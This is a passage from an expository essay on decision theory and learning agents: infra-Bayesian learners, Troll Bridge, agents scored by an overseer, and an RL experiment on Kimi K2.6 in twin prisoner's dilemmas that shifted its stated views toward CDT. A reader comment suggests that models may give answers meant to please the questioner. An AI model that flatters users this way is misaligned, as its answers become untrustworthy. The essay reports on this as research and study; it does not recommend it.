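| FDT | Expected utility if someone sets the decision rule everywhere it operates | Nobody yet knows |

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows what is missing in the last row. Suppose two programs are compiled from the same source code. An engineer could alter one compiled program without changing the other. FDT instead requires working out what would happen if the shared code compiled differently everywhere it is used. One can imagine this, but no engineer can bring it about. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it needs only correlations and seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that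 philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

FDT is therefore incomplete by Kosoy's standard. CDT has a learning method, but a lone learner may be unable to carry it out, because an accurate predictor also foresees the learner's experiments. The learner's trials then measure its act and the predictor's response together, so it comes to believe that its act fills the box.

### Models that leave part of the world open

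An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe. The usual proofs that it will learn to predict well assume that one of these hypotheses is true. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this assumption fails when the world contains a predictor that models the agent, because the agent would need a perfect model of itself to fully model the predictor. None of its hypotheses can be such a model, since the agent must do more computing than any single hypothesis requires.

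Her solution is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose the world is an endless string of zeros and ones, in which every even-numbered digit is zero and the odd-numbered digits follow no pattern the agent could compute. Any single probability distribution also includes predictions about the odd digits, which may be badly wrong. With an incomplete model, the agent can predict that the even digits are zero without making any prediction about the odd ones.

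Mathematically, an incomplete model is the set of all probability distributions compatible with its claims. A model might put the chance of rain between 30% and 45% without assigning probabilities to the values in that range. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for uncertainty to which one cannot assign probabilities. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) proves a convergence theorem for a forecaster that considers many incomplete models. The method gives each model a team of imaginary gamblers, whose bets are sure to be profitable if the model is true.

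To choose with an incomplete model M, the agent takes the policy with the best guaranteed result:

V(π) = min Σ P(o | π) · U(o)

The sum is the expected utility of policy π under one distribution P, and the minimum is over all the distributions in M. Kosoy and Alex Appel built a theory of learning, called infra-Bayesianism, on this rule. An infra-Bayesian agent has credences in incomplete models and revises them as it observes more.

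The theory needs a way to measure whether such an agent has learned. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, and an adversary picks the outcome distribution from a set attached to that option. The agent does not know these sets at first. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best result the sets guarantee. Kosoy gives an algorithm and proves an upper bound on its regret for certain classes of hypotheses. The post *New paper infra-Bayesian decision estimation theory* announces a more general theory of such bounds, though its bounds are looser than the best ones for ordinary learners.

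### Repeated blackmail

The XOR blackmail problem shows what incomplete models add. Its name refers to "exclusive or", a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In each round, an agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that costs $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can perfectly predict the agent. He may send a letter saying that exactly one of these statements is true:

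- There are no termites, and you will pay me $1,000.
- There are termites, and you will not pay me.

He sends the letter if and only if it is truthful.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

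Agents that refuse to pay do better by $990 a round. A CDT agent refuses, since paying does not remove termites. An EDT agent that has received a letter pays, because paying is proof that the house has no termites and refusing is proof that it does.

A learner that averages its rewards will also pay. If it groups together the rounds in which a letter came, it finds that it lost $1,000 whenever it paid and $1,000,000 whenever it refused. These averages are correct, but they omit the rounds without a letter, and the learner's policy affects how often those occur.

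Kosoy's learner considers at least two incomplete models. In the first, termites come in 1% of rounds whatever the agent does, and the timing of letters is unspecified. The 1% has to be the overall rate to fit a refuser's experience, since a refuser who gets a letter always has termites. Under this model, an agent that refuses loses at most $10,000 per round on average, while one that pays could lose up to $11,000, because a letter might come every round.

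Under the rival model, termites never come in a round when the agent pays. This fits everything the agent observes, and the same pattern persuades the averaging learner to pay. But under this model a letter may never come, and the agent can pay only if one does. The agent is therefore guaranteed only that it will lose no more than $1,000,000 a round.

An infra-Bayesian learner aims to do at least as well, in the long run, as any true model on its list guarantees. The rival model places almost no requirement on the learner, but the model with the 1% rate requires an average loss of no more than $10,000, which the learner can achieve only by refusing nearly every time.

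*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works out the example more fully, using a hypothesis that includes the prediction. The agent considers one branch in which the blackmailer predicted payment and another in which he predicted refusal. Any part of a branch in which the agent contradicts the prediction is impossible and adds nothing to the expected loss. An agent that pays does worst if the blackmailer predicted payment, with an expected loss of $10,990. An agent that refuses has an expected loss of $10,000 in either branch. If the blackmailer predicted payment, the 99% of cases with a letter are impossible for an agent that refuses, which leaves a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000.

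The same method leads an infra-Bayesian agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer cannot be in the branch where the predictor left the box empty. The agent also refuses blackmail, and neither CDT nor EDT recommends both. The post describes the theory as an approximation to FDT that a programmer could run. The theory does not always match FDT, and it can fail when a prediction concerns how the agent would respond to something it never sees.

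One can fairly object that, in a single round, this hypothesis contains the answer, since it rules out wrong predictions from the start. Over many rounds, the agent can give up the hypothesis if its predictions fail, although an agent that never considered the hypothesis could not learn it. Kosoy's simpler argument assumes less, since the agent only needs to consider that termites might come at a fixed rate.

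### Experiments with infra-Bayesian learners

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent in 2026 and compared it with ordinary Bayesian ones. As a check, they first gave it a single, complete model in four problems with two options each. Its choices and regret matched those of a Bayesian agent exactly.

They then removed the possibility of learning. One option paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change every round, possibly under an adversary's control. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second option, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 a round, which occurs when the second option pays an average of 0.4 and the first pays 0.7. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first option could have a regret of 0.5. This comparison slightly favours the infra-Bayesian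 agent, because a Bayesian agent that considered all the permitted probabilities equally likely would also have chosen the second option.

In the most informative experiment, agents chose between two options, one that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and one that did so with probability 0.3, without knowing which was which. In risky worlds, the first option was a trap because it also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and acted to do as well as possible in the worst case. The Bayesian agents started with a definite probability of being in a risky world, which was sometimes badly wrong. Some were greedy, taking the option with the highest expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to one's credences and acting as if it were true.

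| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
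| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and its median regret was about one-sixtieth that of a greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led it to keep choosing the worse option, and its median regret was about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian.

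These results support using worst-case reasoning when an agent's prior may be badly wrong. They do not test Kosoy's claim about Newcomb-like problems, because Aryal and colleagues' agent had nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem. Their program also handles only small problems in which the situation does not change, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Weak predictors, impatient agents and last rounds

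Abram Demski, who has worked on similar questions, agreed with Kosoy that decision theory and learning belong together. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, he asked her about cases where a learner might still choose badly.

In one case, the predictor had much less computing power than the agent. Demski worried that the agent would settle on two-boxing, or never settle at all. While two-boxing, the agent would be attracted to a model in which one-boxing would fill the box, but once it one-boxed, it would also be attracted to a model in which it could take both boxes without affecting the prediction.

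Kosoy answered that what the agent learns to do depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, a powerful agent can model it completely, discover that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled, and so one-box. If the predictor studies only the agent's code, the agent will come to two-box. She doubted that every such failure counts against the agent. As a half-serious example, she imagined a "predictor" whose whole program is an instruction to defect, with a note that it defects only because it knows the agent will.

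Demski then supposed that the agent meets the predictor rarely and cares little about the distant future. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, one-boxing today costs $1,000 and secures $1,000,000 at the next meeting. An agent that values a dollar at the next meeting less than a thousandth as much as a dollar today will take both boxes, even though it would prefer to be the sort of agent that predictably takes one.

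Kosoy replied that such an agent should two-box, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. She also finds these agents uninteresting, because an agent that starts out ignorant has to spend time learning, and one that hardly values the future has no reason to.

Demski did not think impatience was the real problem. If the predictor can study the agent's code before they first meet, it may be right in the first round, and a one-boxer would then be richer immediately. He also pointed out that even a patient agent may know it is facing its last Newcomb-like problem. It has no later rounds to influence, so it takes both boxes, and the predictor can foresee this. The agent then has no reason to one-box in the second-to-last round either, because its choice there cannot affect the last one, and the same reasoning applies, going backwards, to many earlier rounds.

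In response, Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor gets the first round right. She said the agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors, and would then have a model in which one-boxing leads to a full box. She added that an agent much more powerful than its predictor could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that it could, but would have no motive to.

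They came closer to agreement when Demski suggested that the agent could make its decision early in its deliberation, while a slow predictor could still follow its reasoning. Kosoy sketched how an agent might learn to do this. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent at the start of each round and succeeds unless the agent runs programs that take too much computation to simulate. The agent can then learn an incomplete model in which the predictor cooperates if the agent uses little computation and cooperates. This would help even in the last round, since the benefit comes in the same round as the choice. But the agent would need earlier rounds to learn the model, and it would have to apply the model to the last round as well.

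### Learning what the other act would have done

Kosoy's learner never has to decide what would have happened if it had acted differently. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, instead proposes that agents learn this. He compares beliefs about what would have happened to probabilities. People worked out the rules of probability without first finding the one correct credence for every statement, and he hopes that a few rules will likewise be enough to separate reasonable beliefs about untaken acts from unreasonable ones.

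The minimal rule is that if an agent takes an act, its beliefs about that act must match what happened. Demski argues that this rule alone is too weak. He considers a Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the big one, in which the agent's credence that it will one-box is 0.5. A physical hypothesis holds the contents fixed, while a logical hypothesis lets them vary with the act.

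| | Payoff of one-boxing | Payoff of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis | $5 | $6 |
| Logical hypothesis | $10 | $1 |
| What the agent finds if it takes the act | $10 | $1 |

The logical hypothesis is right about whichever act the agent takes, but the agent may still not come to believe it. Demski examines this using logical induction, a method in which programs called traders bet on statements and the market prices serve as the agent's credences. If the agent one-boxes and finds $10, the result is consistent with both hypotheses. But the physical hypothesis implies that two-boxing would have paid $11, since the box was full. If most of the market bets on that hypothesis, the market's estimate for two-boxing moves to $11 and stays there, because no result will contradict it. The trader who bet on $1 probably loses its money, even though it was right about everything the agent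 could check.

A possible remedy is to refund all bets on the act the agent did not take, so that only bets on the act it took count. The logical hypothesis would then win every round like this one. A defender of CDT would object that the refund discards the comparison she cares about most.

Demski has another reason for wanting these beliefs to agree with EDT's. He argues that if an agent's expectations about what an act would do differ from its expectations conditional on taking the act, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. He still rejects simply calculating the first set of expectations from the second, as EDT does, because of a problem called Troll Bridge.

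### Troll Bridge

An agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and nothing if it stays put. If it crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. The post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, shows that an agent's own reasoning can lead it not to cross.

In the simplest version, the agent looks for proofs of what each act would yield and takes the act with the highest provable value. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent, meaning that it can prove a contradiction. The agent can then reason as follows:

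1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing yields something better.
3. I would then have proved a contradiction, so the troll would blow up the bridge.
4. So if I can prove that crossing yields −10, it really does yield −10.

By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, so it does not cross.

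An agent that weighs probabilities makes the same mistake. The mistake therefore cannot be dismissed as a harmless result of requiring proof, which leaves an agent unable to be sure that its own logic is consistent. EDT cannot assign a value to an act that the agent is certain it will not take, so some designs avoid this certainty by having the agent take any act whose probability is zero. If the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses for that reason, a similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing would end badly, and it refuses to cross even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001.

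Experience may not help. A learner that uses logical induction might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, before it discovers the proof. It then stops crossing, regardless of its initial beliefs. An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't reason about proofs. It will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic, but may never learn to cross if it tries only as an experiment and the troll punishes experiments.

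A commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crossed would have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The author replied by comparing the agent to a chess player, who has to work out where a move leads without first assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise she might avoid a good move because it looks mad, even though her avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

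Demski proposes keeping beliefs about what an act would do separate from conditional expectations, while ensuring that the two agree in practice. The agent could then still expect 10 from crossing even if, hypothetically, it had proved that crossing yields −10. It would cross because crossing looked good, which is not a dumb reason, so the troll would not blow up the bridge and the proof would fail. Demski had not constructed an agent that works this way, so his proposal is a list of requirements for a theory.

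In a discussion of the proposal with Kosoy, he said it was unclear how to set up an interesting Troll Bridge problem for an infra-Bayesian agent. He found it plausible that such an agent would eventually discard any model that failed. It would then solve the problem without showing what the correct reasoning is.

### Hypotheses that keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do without beliefs about untaken acts altogether. Their agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Before each decision, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent chooses an option and makes its own estimate of the reward. It is rational, in their sense, if it meets two conditions:

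- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent tests it again and again, and the hypothesis falls further and further short of its promises.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much goes broke. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. The allowance shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so even a bankrupt hypothesis can eventually bid again.

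In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, dividing the prizes by $1,001,000 puts them on the required scale. The hypothesis "take both boxes and get 1" receives about 0.001 each time it wins, so it loses nearly everything it bid. The hypothesis "take one box and get 0.999" receives about 0.999 each time it wins. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always yields at least a certain amount when chosen, and the agent can efficiently identify that option and amount, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run. Since taking one box always yields about 0.999, the agent learns to take one box.

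This result does not extend to Bell and colleagues' predictor, which has access only to the agent's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing then has no guaranteed payoff, while two-boxing always yields at least the 5 in the clear box.

Ignoring untaken options also lets the agent handle problems in which it could not meet other standards, such as low regret. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent takes, the other would have paid more, so an agent that cannot randomise will have high regret. The agent in the auction learns that taking the second option always pays 0, and settles on the first, which pays 0.5. Two agents of this type can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, although they may settle on other outcomes instead.

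Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally side with EDT, and their theorem suggests that the agents would pay in XOR blackmail. Once a letter has come, a hypothesis that promises a loss of only $1,000 from paying is always right, whereas refusing always goes with a loss of $1,000,000. The infra-Bayesian learner refuses because it compares what its models guarantee for a whole round, before it knows whether a letter will come. Both learners acquire their decision rule and their model of the world together, but the designer has already decided whether a guarantee is assessed from the start of the round or from the arrival of the letter.

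## How the scoring of past choices brings in a decision theory

To learn which decision theory to follow, an agent needs a score for each of its past choices. Ideally, the scores would not favour any theory in advance. But some agents get their scores from a judge, who needs a decision theory to estimate what a choice was worth. When the score is simply the money an agent received, supporters of every theory agree on the amount, but the agent still has to compare it with something, and CDT and EDT favour different comparisons.

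### Agents that work for an overseer's score

In his 2019 analysis of agents that maximise an overseer's score, Oesterheld points out that two decision theories are at work. The agent uses one to choose the act that it expects to score highest, and the overseer uses the other to calculate the score. Write a for the act, o for whatever the overseer observes afterwards, U for the utility she wants the agent to produce, and E for an expected value. She can calculate the reward r in two ways:

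Evidential overseer: r = E[U | a, o]

Causal overseer: r = E[U | do(a), o]

An EDT agent then picks the act with the highest E[r | a], and a CDT agent picks the act with the highest E[r | do(a)].

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes and a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made. She will score $1,000 as 1,000 whichever theory she accepts, because once she knows the amount, the agent's choice gives her no further evidence about it. The agent is in effect trying to make money, so its own theory determines what it does. An EDT agent expects $900,000 from one-boxing and $101,000 from two-boxing, so it takes one box, while a CDT agent takes both.

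Now suppose the money goes straight to a cause the overseer supports and she never learns the amount, so she has to base the score on the act alone. An evidential overseer gives 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. The causal overseer described earlier gives 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. If the agent knows how the overseer calculates the score, CDT and EDT agree about which act will score higher, because the act causes the score. The overseer's theory therefore determines what the agent does.

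| Agent | Overseer | If she sees the money | If she sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | Two-box | Two-box |
| CDT | EDT | Two-box | One-box |
| EDT | CDT | One-box | Two-box |
| EDT | EDT | One-box | One-box |

Oesterheld's proof uses the law of total expectation, according to which an agent cannot expect further evidence to move its estimate in any particular direction. For an EDT agent with an evidential overseer, this means that

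E[ E[U | a, o] | a ] = E[U | a]

The left side is the score the agent expects after act a, and the right side is the EDT value of that act. The overseer may know more than the agent when she calculates the score, but the agent cannot predict whether her extra knowledge will raise or lower it.

The right-hand column of the table matters most when nobody can observe the results. Oesterheld's example is an agent whose decisions correlate with those of agents in distant parts of the universe, as in the evidentialist's wager. The overseer will never see whether the distant agents cured anyone, so her decision theory determines whether the agent acts as if those cures count.

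A causal overseer who sees only the act agrees with her evidential colleague that a player who took both boxes has probably ended up with $1,000, so she estimates a two-boxer's winnings at $101,000. If she uses her estimates as scores, the agent will learn that one-boxing scores higher. To make it take both boxes, she has to score two-boxing at $501,000, which she knows is far too high. Oesterheld thinks she might reasonably do this, because her main aim is arguably to get the agent to choose correctly.

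Many real overseers would see the results only sometimes. Suppose the agent knows what share of rounds the overseer checks the money in, but not which rounds. An EDT agent with a causal overseer will take one box if she checks more than one round in 800. A CDT agent with an evidential overseer will also take one box, unless she checks more than 799 rounds in 800. The calculation is the same as in MacAskill's mixture of theories, with the share of rounds in place of a credence. EDT usually prevails in both cases because the choice makes a much larger difference to expected money under EDT than under CDT.

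Oesterheld concludes that if designers want the overseer's theory to govern the agent, the overseer must score each act before she learns anything new about its results. Her scores will then be less accurate, and the agent may learn more slowly. If she will look at both the act and the results, the designers need to give the agent and the overseer the same theory.

The analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world and follows CDT or EDT. A learner that starts with neither theory has only its scores and a training method that uses them to change its behaviour. The training method can then determine how the agent chooses, as a decision theory would, even if every score is an exact count of what the agent received.

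### Training Kimi K2.6 to play against itself

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) tested what this can do to a language model, using reinforcement learning (RL) on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. In each game, Kimi could in effect give up one point so that another copy of itself gained two. If both copies cooperated, each got 1, and if both defected, each got 0. A lone cooperator lost 1 and a lone defector gained 2.

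The experimenters sampled a group of answers to the same prompt and scored each one by the points it would earn, on average, against the others. Suppose a share p of the answers cooperate. In a large group,

a cooperator scores p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

a defector scores p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

the group averages p × (2p − 1) + (1 − p) × 2p = p

The training method then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. A defector always scores p above the average, and a cooperator always scores 1 − p below it.

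| Share that cooperate | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Training therefore reinforces defection as long as the group contains both kinds of answer, and the average falls towards 0 as defection spreads. If every answer in the group is the same, training changes nothing, so a model that already cooperated every time would keep cooperating.

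In this experiment, CDT comes in through the comparison between answers, not through a judge's estimate of what an act was worth. All the answers in a group come from the same model, so an answer that cooperates and one that defects face twins that are equally likely to cooperate. Comparing their scores therefore holds the twin's behaviour fixed, as a CDT agent does. Bell and colleagues' theorem about ratifiable policies describes the same effect in learners that keep a table of values.

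A reader of the post objected that subtracting the average makes a group in which everyone cooperates look the same as one in which everyone defects. That is true, but subtracting the average mainly removes noise. Leaving the average in would not change the direction of training, because a defector would still score 1 more than a cooperator.

The same reader called the falling rewards a catastrophic failure of the training method. The experimenters replied that the trained model would do better than the original against the same opponent. Both are right. Suppose the original cooperates 90% of the time and the trained model never does. Against the original, the trained model earns 1.8 and another copy of the original earns 0.9. When each model plays a copy of itself, the trained model earns 0 and the original earns 0.9. Whether training improved the model depends on whether the opponent changes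 too, much as the results of Greene's experiments depended on what the experimenter varied.

Kimi trained on 32 prompts, with 16 answers to each prompt at every step, until its behaviour stopped changing after 70 steps. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "twin", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game. In one prompt, two stalls at a one-day fair must each hold or slash their price, and the other vendor is "another instance of this model with the same weights". At the start of training, Kimi reasoned at length and decided to hold its price because its copy would do the same. At the end, it noted that slashing was better whatever the other vendor did, and slashed its price.

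Half the prompts offered a lone defector 10 points instead of 2. If the model cooperates with probability p, its average score in these games is 9p − 8p², which is highest when p is about 56%. Even an agent that chose the best policy for all its copies would therefore sometimes defect, so these games test CDT against its rivals less clearly than the games with a prize of 2.

### What changed in Kimi's stated views

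Unsurprisingly, a model defects more after training that rewards defection. The experimenters also tested whether it would come to favour CDT in the abstract. They asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. When it favoured another theory, it mostly named FDT or UDT, not EDT.

They also used DTBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about predictors, copies and other Newcomb-like problems that Oesterheld and several co-authors introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions test capability and have objectively correct answers. One might ask, for example, what a given theory recommends in some situation. Random guessing would get 40% of these right. The other 130 questions ask for the model's own attitude, such as whether it would recommend one-boxing,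 and have no official right answer.

On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. If each change had been equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least this uneven in favour of CDT would occur about five times in a million. That figure overstates the evidence because it treats the questions as independent, and many of them resemble each other. The net shift to CDT was 22 answers, about a third of those that had sided with EDT.

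Only three of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties and three were abstract. The other three were stag hunts, games in which cooperating is the best choice if the other player also cooperates. The change therefore extended well beyond the game Kimi had practised. Confusion about the theories doesn't seem to explain it, since Kimi still answered almost 90% of the capability questions correctly after training.

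But Kimi did not apply its new view consistently. Before training, it never said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, and afterwards it said so in 18 of 20 answers. The experimenters also asked whether LessWrong, where most users favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that game. Kimi answered no all 20 times, before and after training. Someone who thought cooperation was irrational should have answered yes to both questions. Training seems to have changed which arguments Kimi tends to produce for a given wording, without giving it a settled belief in CDT.

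### What other models say

The Kimi experimenters note the opposite trend among leading models, with more capable models so far less sympathetic to CDT. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct theory 100 times each, both named FDT every time. In an informal check posted on LessWrong, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, every model questioned chose to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. FDT recommends both choices, but a follower of EDT who accepts the tickle defence would make them too.

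The models' agreement is weak evidence for any theory, because they learned from overlapping collections of human writing. The post suggests that they may be repeating views common among people who discuss decision theory online. A reader of the Kimi post offered another explanation: models give answers that seem likely to please the questioner. FDT is obscure, so a person who brings it up probably favors it. This could explain why the answers are unanimous, but not why Kimi's answers changed, since the experimenters asked the same questions before and after training.

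Models now understand the theories well enough that confusion probably doesn't explain their answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of DTBench's capability questions right. Their index of reasoning ability includes those questions but not the attitude questions.

The attitude scores need careful interpretation because a model might give the CDT answer to some questions for reasons unrelated to CDT. Cooper identified such "confounded" questions by going through the answers of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7. In one, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will produce an agent whose behavior fits CDT better than EDT, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn her. Opus said no each time, which counts as the CDT answer, but a supporter of EDT might also say no because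 the user never asked about decision theory.

Cooper set these questions aside and found 17 others on which Opus did not fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT and FDT recommend the same answer, so a preference for FDT could not explain the disagreement. One was a disguised smoking lesion problem, in which Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking, although FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both favour smoking. So a model can depart from FDT on particular questions even if it names FDT as its favourite theory every time.

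DTBench also has few questions that separate EDT from updateless theories. So the apparent shift in Kimi's answers from EDT to CDT may have been a shift away from FDT or UDT, which appeared more often than EDT in Kimi's explanations of its choices.

### Whether defecting was the right choice

One reader who generally prefers FDT objected that FDT probably recommends defecting in this training setup too. If so, the training taught Kimi the right act, but Kimi was wrong to treat the training as support for CDT in particular.

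The objection is strongest if the agent wants training to reinforce its answer. Training makes an answer more likely only if it scores above its group's average. A cooperator can never score above the average, and ties it only when everyone cooperates, while a defector can never score below it. An agent with this goal therefore has a reason to defect and none to cooperate, whichever decision theory it follows. But Kimi's prompts promised points, with no mention that the trainer would subtract the average.

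Even an EDT agent that wants only points may defect if it is sure enough of its own probability of cooperating. The two copies share this probability but choose separately, so the agent's choice is evidence about its twin's only if the agent is unsure of the probability. The same is true with a predictor who knows only the agent's probabilities. With the original payoffs, an EDT agent cooperates only if its twin's chance of cooperating is more than 50 percentage points higher given that the agent cooperates than given that it defects.

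| What the agent believes about its probability of cooperating | Twin cooperates, if the agent does | Twin cooperates, if the agent defects | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is either 0 or 1, equally likely | 100% | 0% | Cooperating |
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 67% | 33% | Defecting |
| It is exactly 0.5 | 50% | 50% | Defecting |

The experimenters point out that a model may not be able to tell by introspection how often it cooperates, just as people don't know how often they play paper in rock-paper-scissors, so it is unclear which row describes Kimi. An updateless agent avoids this question because it chooses p, its probability of cooperating. If its goal is to score points and a lone defector gets 2, it will cooperate every time, because its average score is p.

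Kimi's views changed even if the objection is right, but the objection, if anything, makes the change harder to justify. When several theories recommend defecting, the success of defection is no reason to prefer CDT to the others. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that a more careful model could follow FDT throughout. It would defect in training because its acts there are no evidence about its surroundings, and cooperate after release if its acts there are evidence. The reader who raised the objection suggested a simpler explanation for Kimi's shift, which is that the argument that CDT recommends defecting is more straightforward, and people who write about the prisoner's dilemma associate defection with CDT.

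### Other ways to score the same game

A trainer could keep the game and its payoffs and still push the model towards cooperating. Readers of the two discussions suggested several ways to do this. The figures below use the version in which a lone defector gets 2:

| What the trainer scores | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer's points against other answers from the same model | 2p − 1 | 2p | Defecting |
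| The pair's total points | 1 + p | p | Cooperating |
| Each answer's points against a twin with the same random choices | 1 | 0 | Cooperating |
| Whole versions of the model, each playing its own copies | An average of 1, if it always cooperates | An average of 0, if it always defects | Cooperating |

Scoring the pair's total changes the agent's goal. Cooperating adds 1 to the total whatever the twin does, so a CDT agent that wanted a high total would cooperate too. The experimenters think AI companies probably reward teams this way when they train models to work together. One of the readers expected such training to move models towards EDT and FDT, because models associate these theories with cooperating in such games. If that happened, the models would again be changing their views for a bad reason, since CDT also recommends cooperating when the goal is a high total.

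In the last two rows, the agent still wants points for itself, but the twin's behaviour varies with whatever the trainer is comparing. When the random choices are matched, the twin repeats each of the agent's acts, so an agent that cooperates always faces a twin that cooperates. Scoring whole versions of the agent has the same effect as the evolution in Albert and Heiner's model, because a version that cooperates more often also faces a more cooperative twin.

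A trainer who relied on a judge could get either result. If an AI judge saw only one player's choice and took into account that copies usually choose alike, it would predict that cooperators do well and score them highly. A judge that used causal decision theory would score a defector 1 higher than a cooperator.

All of these methods report accurately what everyone received, but they differ in which scores they compare and in what can vary between those scores. A trainer has to decide both before there are any results to learn from.

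### How far the result extends

The Kimi experimenters claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple game and designed the training to make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies will train their models on games this close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. More ordinary training with several agents may create similar pressure. This pressure would probably be weaker and noisier, but there could be much more of it. Companies might also be able to override the effect by training models directly towards the views they want. The experimenters have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

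The result also comes from one model and one main training run, although an earlier run with changing conditions gave broadly similar results. A useful control would train another copy of Kimi on games in which every theory recommends the less cooperative act. If that copy also endorsed CDT more often after training, the cause would be a loose association between CDT and selfish choices rather than anything particular to Newcomb-like problems.

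Even with these limits, the experiment shows that rewarding a model's choices can change its stated views without anyone assessing its arguments. Kimi wrote out reasons before each choice, but only the choice was scored. Defecting received the same score whether the argument for it was good or poor, so training made both kinds of argument more likely. The arguments for CDT that Kimi gave afterwards may be sound, but the fact that it gave them more readily is not evidence that they are.

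One reader wondered whether Kimi would move back towards its earlier views if someone explained the training to it. By Bayes' rule, it should discount the change in its views, because the scoring method would have favoured defecting whether or not CDT was correct. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it was for the agent that watched 100 rounds of Newcomb's problem.

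## Whether experience can teach an updateless rule

An updateless rule sometimes requires an agent to disregard what it has seen, and it is unclear how observation could give it a reason to adopt such a rule. People learn to ignore some observations, such as their first impressions of strangers, by comparing them with what they find out later. But when an updateless agent gives something up, there may be nothing it can find out later that would show whether it was right to do so.

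### Counterfactual mugging

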